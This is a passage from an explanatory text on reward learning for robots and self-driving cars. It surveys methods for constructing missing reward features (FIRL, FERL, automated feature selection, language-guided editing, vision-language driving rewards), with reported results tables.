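In the pedestrian example, the missing feature was a combination of two existing ones, driving fast and having a pedestrian near. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm called FIRL that finds such combinations from demonstrations. The designer supplies simple building blocks, such as the car's lane, its speed and whether a police car is near. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

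1. Find a reward for each state that makes the demonstrated driving optimal, while staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
2. Fit a regression tree to this reward. The tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no tests on the building blocks, and each group of states at the end of a branch becomes a new feature.

A tree that tests first for a pedestrian and then for speed ends in four groups, one for each cell of the designer's table. These groups reproduce the table exactly with weights of 1 for driving fast on a clear road, −1 for driving fast near a pedestrian, and 0 for the other two.

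Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two expert drivers. The "lawful" driver goes fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" goes fast but not near police cars. Both preferences depend on combinations, and the feature list also contained many irrelevant features. The competitors included Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning (MMP), which also learns a weighted sum. A third, MMPBoost, adds combined features by training classifiers to tell the expert's states from those its own policy visits. Each cell gives the result for the lawful driver, then for the outlaw:

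| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 2.41 / 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% / 24.2% | 0.025 / 0.027 | 2.31 / 2.38 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% / 24.8% | 0.088 / 0.073 | 2.41 / 2.54 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% / 26.7% | 0.113 / 0.090 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
| MMP | 27.0% / 27.2% | 0.111 / 0.096 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
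| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% / 39.3% | 0.202 / 0.164 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7% / 41.4% | 0.220 / 0.184 | 1.05 / 1.05 |

FIRL came about four times closer to the experts' feature expectations than MMP did, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm barely beat the random baseline. No single measure is enough to judge a method. MMP mispredicted only a few percentage points more actions than FIRL, but its car soon slowed to the lowest speed. MMPBoost with one starting feature matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly, but its car sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful driver never does.

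Ordinary MMPBoost can also combine features, but it did no better than MMP. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant features, which MMPBoost has no way to discard. They ran all the methods themselves, so the inventors of a competing method might have got better results from it, though Levine and colleagues did try various settings for MMPBoost.

Logical tests suit lanes and speed levels better than continuous quantities. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) replaced the tree with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. They tested it on demonstrations by a human driver who kept to speed 2 or below near police cars. Both methods still need the designer to supply the basic features, and neither can work out where the cyclists are from lane and speed alone.

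### Teaching one feature at a time

A person can supply a missing feature directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called feature-expansive reward learning, or FERL. When someone corrects the robot and a very low estimate of β indicates that no known feature explains the correction, the robot asks the person to teach it a new one.

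The person teaches the robot a feature with *feature traces*. To teach closeness to a laptop, they hold the robot's arm directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. The feature's value should never increase along a trace. The person doesn't have to assign a number to any position, which people do unreliably.

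A small neural network φ turns the robot's raw measurements into the value of the new feature. For two states on the same trace, the probability that the earlier one has the higher value follows the formula for comparing two drives, with φ in place of the return. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all such pairs. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31; swapping the values gives 27% and 1.31. A second loss encourages the network to give all traces the same high value at the start and the same low value at the end. In one set of experiments, an average trace had 31 states, or 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide about 4,650 comparisons. Many are nearly redundant, but together they still provide a lot of information for ten movements of the arm. The robot then adds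 the feature to its linear reward and learns the weight from corrections or demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations by the maximum-entropy method. In the first test, both methods started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations. They also improved steadily with more data, while the network's did not. FERL still did better when 12 novices taught the features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, even though the network had expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights of the novices' features.

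In a harder test, both methods started without any features. FERL received ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, and the network received 10 to 30 demonstrations. When the true reward had a single simple feature, the two methods produced about equally good behaviour. With two or three features, FERL did better when experts had taught the features but had no significant advantage when the novices had.

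The awkward simulator may explain part of that result, as Bobu and colleagues suggest. But the tests favoured FERL in one way, because the true reward was always a weighted sum of the features people were teaching.

FERL still needs someone to know which feature is missing. The researchers told the novices which features to teach, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. They also expect that slowing down near objects, which matters for driving, would be harder to teach than distance. The networks learned poorly from positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in the data, so the researchers had to choose by hand which kind of measurement to give each network.

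### Selecting from many candidates

If an algorithm can generate the missing feature along with many others, nobody has to name it. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) use every measurement in the state, its square, and the product of every pair as candidate features. A state with d measurements has d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 14 when d is four.

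The products include interactions, such as *fast* × *near* in the pedestrian example. Matching the averages of all the candidates also matches the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. The two cars in that example had identical feature totals, but they can be told apart by their covariances, which have opposite signs.

When there are many candidate features, some will fit the demonstrations by coincidence. To choose among the candidates, Baimukashev and colleagues use the maximum-entropy model, in which the logarithm of a trajectory's probability equals its return minus a constant. They estimate each demonstration's probability from how often the full set of demonstrations visits similar states. Then they test how well each candidate alone predicts these probabilities, keep the best ones and learn the weights as usual.

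They tried this on three standard control problems, with demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. *Pendulum* and *Acrobot* involve swinging up a pendulum with one or two links, and *CartPole* involves balancing a pole on a cart. The table shows the average true reward:

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
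| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected candidates | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The researchers picked features by hand through trial and error and still failed on two of the three problems. Squares and products accounted for most of the difference on Pendulum and Acrobot, while selecting features was essential on CartPole.

A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea to simulated walking and running robots and added products of three measurements. Its rewards have 10 to 20 weights, compared with 609 parameters in the neural networks of two competing methods. On a two-legged walker, the selected features led to an average true reward of 3,108, compared with 1,233 for hand-picked features and 4,242 for the expert.

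A reward this short is also easy to edit. Changing one weight raised a running robot's average velocity from 0.12 to 0.17 or lowered it to 0.09, though the velocity varied about as much within each setting as between settings. But a short formula can still be hard to interpret, since few people could say what a weight on the product of three joint measurements means.

The selection step also assumes that the driver wants whatever is common in the demonstrations. A commuter who spends half of every trip in a queue often stands still, so features that favour standing still may look important.

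### Learning the reward from raw measurements

A neural network can learn both the features and how to combine them directly from positions, speeds or camera images. Nobody has to list the features by hand, and the reward can depend on any interaction among the inputs. But the network can't respond to anything the inputs don't record.

A network that learns its own features needs more data, because many more rewards fit the same demonstrations. Someone who keeps a cup away from a laptop may also happen to hold it upright and move it in a curve, and the network could learn to reward any of the three. Comparisons don't resolve this ambiguity quickly either. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) note in *Masked IRL* that learning a single reward often takes thousands of comparisons.

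A neural network is also harder to inspect. Knox and colleagues could calculate from published formulas that a crash scored higher than staying parked. With a network, a designer can run the same test on particular drives but can't read off which inputs matter. A short list of features is easier to check, but it may omit something that a learned representation could express.

A check can also miss a reward that relies on a stand-in, as when the right lane stood in for cyclists. A network that learns from raw measurements has many more possible stand-ins, such as the trees along the streets where people's preferred drives happened to take place. Jeremy Tien and colleagues found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant inputs, mistakes in people's answers and missing information about the state all made such errors worse.

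Later researchers have tried to tell the network which inputs matter. Hwang and colleagues gave a robot arm the task of handing over a mug near a laptop, a table and a person. The state has 19 numbers. For each demonstration and its instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model (GPT-4o) marks the numbers that are relevant. Training then minimises:

(misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × (change in reward when an irrelevant number changes)

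To measure the second term, the researchers add random noise to each irrelevant number in turn. Deleting the numbers instead would destroy useful information if any were wrongly marked as irrelevant. If the instruction is only "Stay away", another model (GPT-5) compares the demonstration with the shortest path to identify what the person was avoiding.

Hwang and colleagues simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences after excluding the case where all five are ignored. The researchers report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. But the five features were easy to name in an instruction. If nobody mentions an important feature, the model may mark it as irrelevant, and the second term will then train the network to ignore it.

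*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people for their reasons as well as their preferences, and trains the network to predict both. The reasons give the network more to learn from than a choice between two clips alone, although people can only give reasons they are aware of.

### Turning a spoken correction into a feature

Language can also change an explicit list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method called FLEX, which uses what people say to choose the features and demonstrations to set the weights. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and its user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model makes up to three changes:

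- Add: if no existing feature covers the complaint, it names a new one, here closeness to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
- Generalise: it infers the broader intention and extends the feature to other electronics.
- Mask: it removes features that it considers irrelevant, such as closeness to a bowl.

The researchers tested FLEX on a grid, in a simulated table-top task and on a real robot with corrections in people's own words. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. On the grid, an earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The researchers report that FLEX consistently scored higher than the methods they compared it with and needed all three operations.

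The result is still a short weighted sum that a designer can read, but each change is a guess. The user never said that the bowl didn't matter, so masking it could again leave out something the user cares about. A designer would have to review the features the model removed as carefully as the ones it added.

A reward can use the right features and still combine them in the wrong formula. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. It correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which the task treats as a fault. The researchers found that this reward favoured not walking. Their method adds a correction learned from people's preferences to the written reward, so the correction first had to undo part of what the model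 had written.

### Vision models that judge the road

A vision-language model can judge how risky a driving scene looks, which is hard to put into a formula. For example, a pedestrian waiting on the pavement may be as far from the car as one about to step into the road. The reward in Huang and colleagues' *DriveVLM-RL* uses such judgements to set the car's target speed.

The reward starts with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP compares an overhead view of the road with two fixed sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a crash between two cars. The basic safety score is the clear-road score minus the crash score, divided by two. If a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user in the front camera's view, a larger model uses recent frames to describe the danger in a sentence. CLIP then compares the camera image with that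 sentence and with the clear-road sentence, and the reward adds half the difference between the two scores to the safety score.

Suppose the overhead view scores 0.30 for the clear road and 0.20 for the crash, giving a safety score of 0.05. Rescaling the range from −0.1 to 0.2 to run from 0 to 1 turns 0.05 into 0.5, so the target is half the maximum speed. If a pedestrian then steps out, and the camera image scores 0.20 for the clear road and 0.30 for "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead", the safety score drops by 0.05 to 0 and the target falls to a third of the maximum speed. The final reward multiplies a score for matching this target by hand-written scores for lane position, heading and stability. In a collision, a large penalty replaces the product.

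Huang and colleagues trained cars in one CARLA town and tested them there on ten routes, with three training runs per method:

| Reward | Successful drives | Collisions per drive | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, emphasising speed | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| Hand-written, emphasising smoothness | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 |
| CLIP with fixed sentences | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

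The clearest advantage of DriveVLM-RL's reward is that it led to much slower collisions. The top two methods' success rates are too close to tell apart, given standard deviations of 10 and 15 percentage points. In four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL succeeded on only 6% of drives, compared with 14% for the reward that emphasises smoothness, but its average collision speed was again the lowest, at 4.9 km/h. On empty streets in the training town, the smoothness reward succeeded on 90% of drives and DriveVLM-RL on 70%.

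Vision models made poor rewards without hand-written driving terms. Cars trained with three image-based rewards from robotics averaged less than 0.2 km/h in the same tests and never completed a route. Wasif and colleagues' car also almost stopped without its hand-written terms.

Checking a vision model's judgements is difficult. Wasif and colleagues compared their reward's scores in the simulator with its scores on 10,000 real dash-cam frames, converted to overhead views, and found similar distributions. This suggests that real images don't disrupt the scoring, but it doesn't show that dangerous scenes get low scores, because a model that assigned scores at random would also have the same distribution in both places.

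The sentences and object categories in these systems are also chosen by hand, so they can leave things out. When Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalty, the reward with fixed sentences led to the fewest collisions with vehicles but the most with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, an average of 608 during training. Its description of danger, "Two cars have collided with each other on the road," mentioned only cars. DriveVLM-RL reduced that number to 476, though results varied widely between runs. It uses the larger model only when the detector finds one of 11 kinds of road user. These include elephants, zebras and giraffes, but a mattress that has fallen off a lorry would not trigger the larger model.
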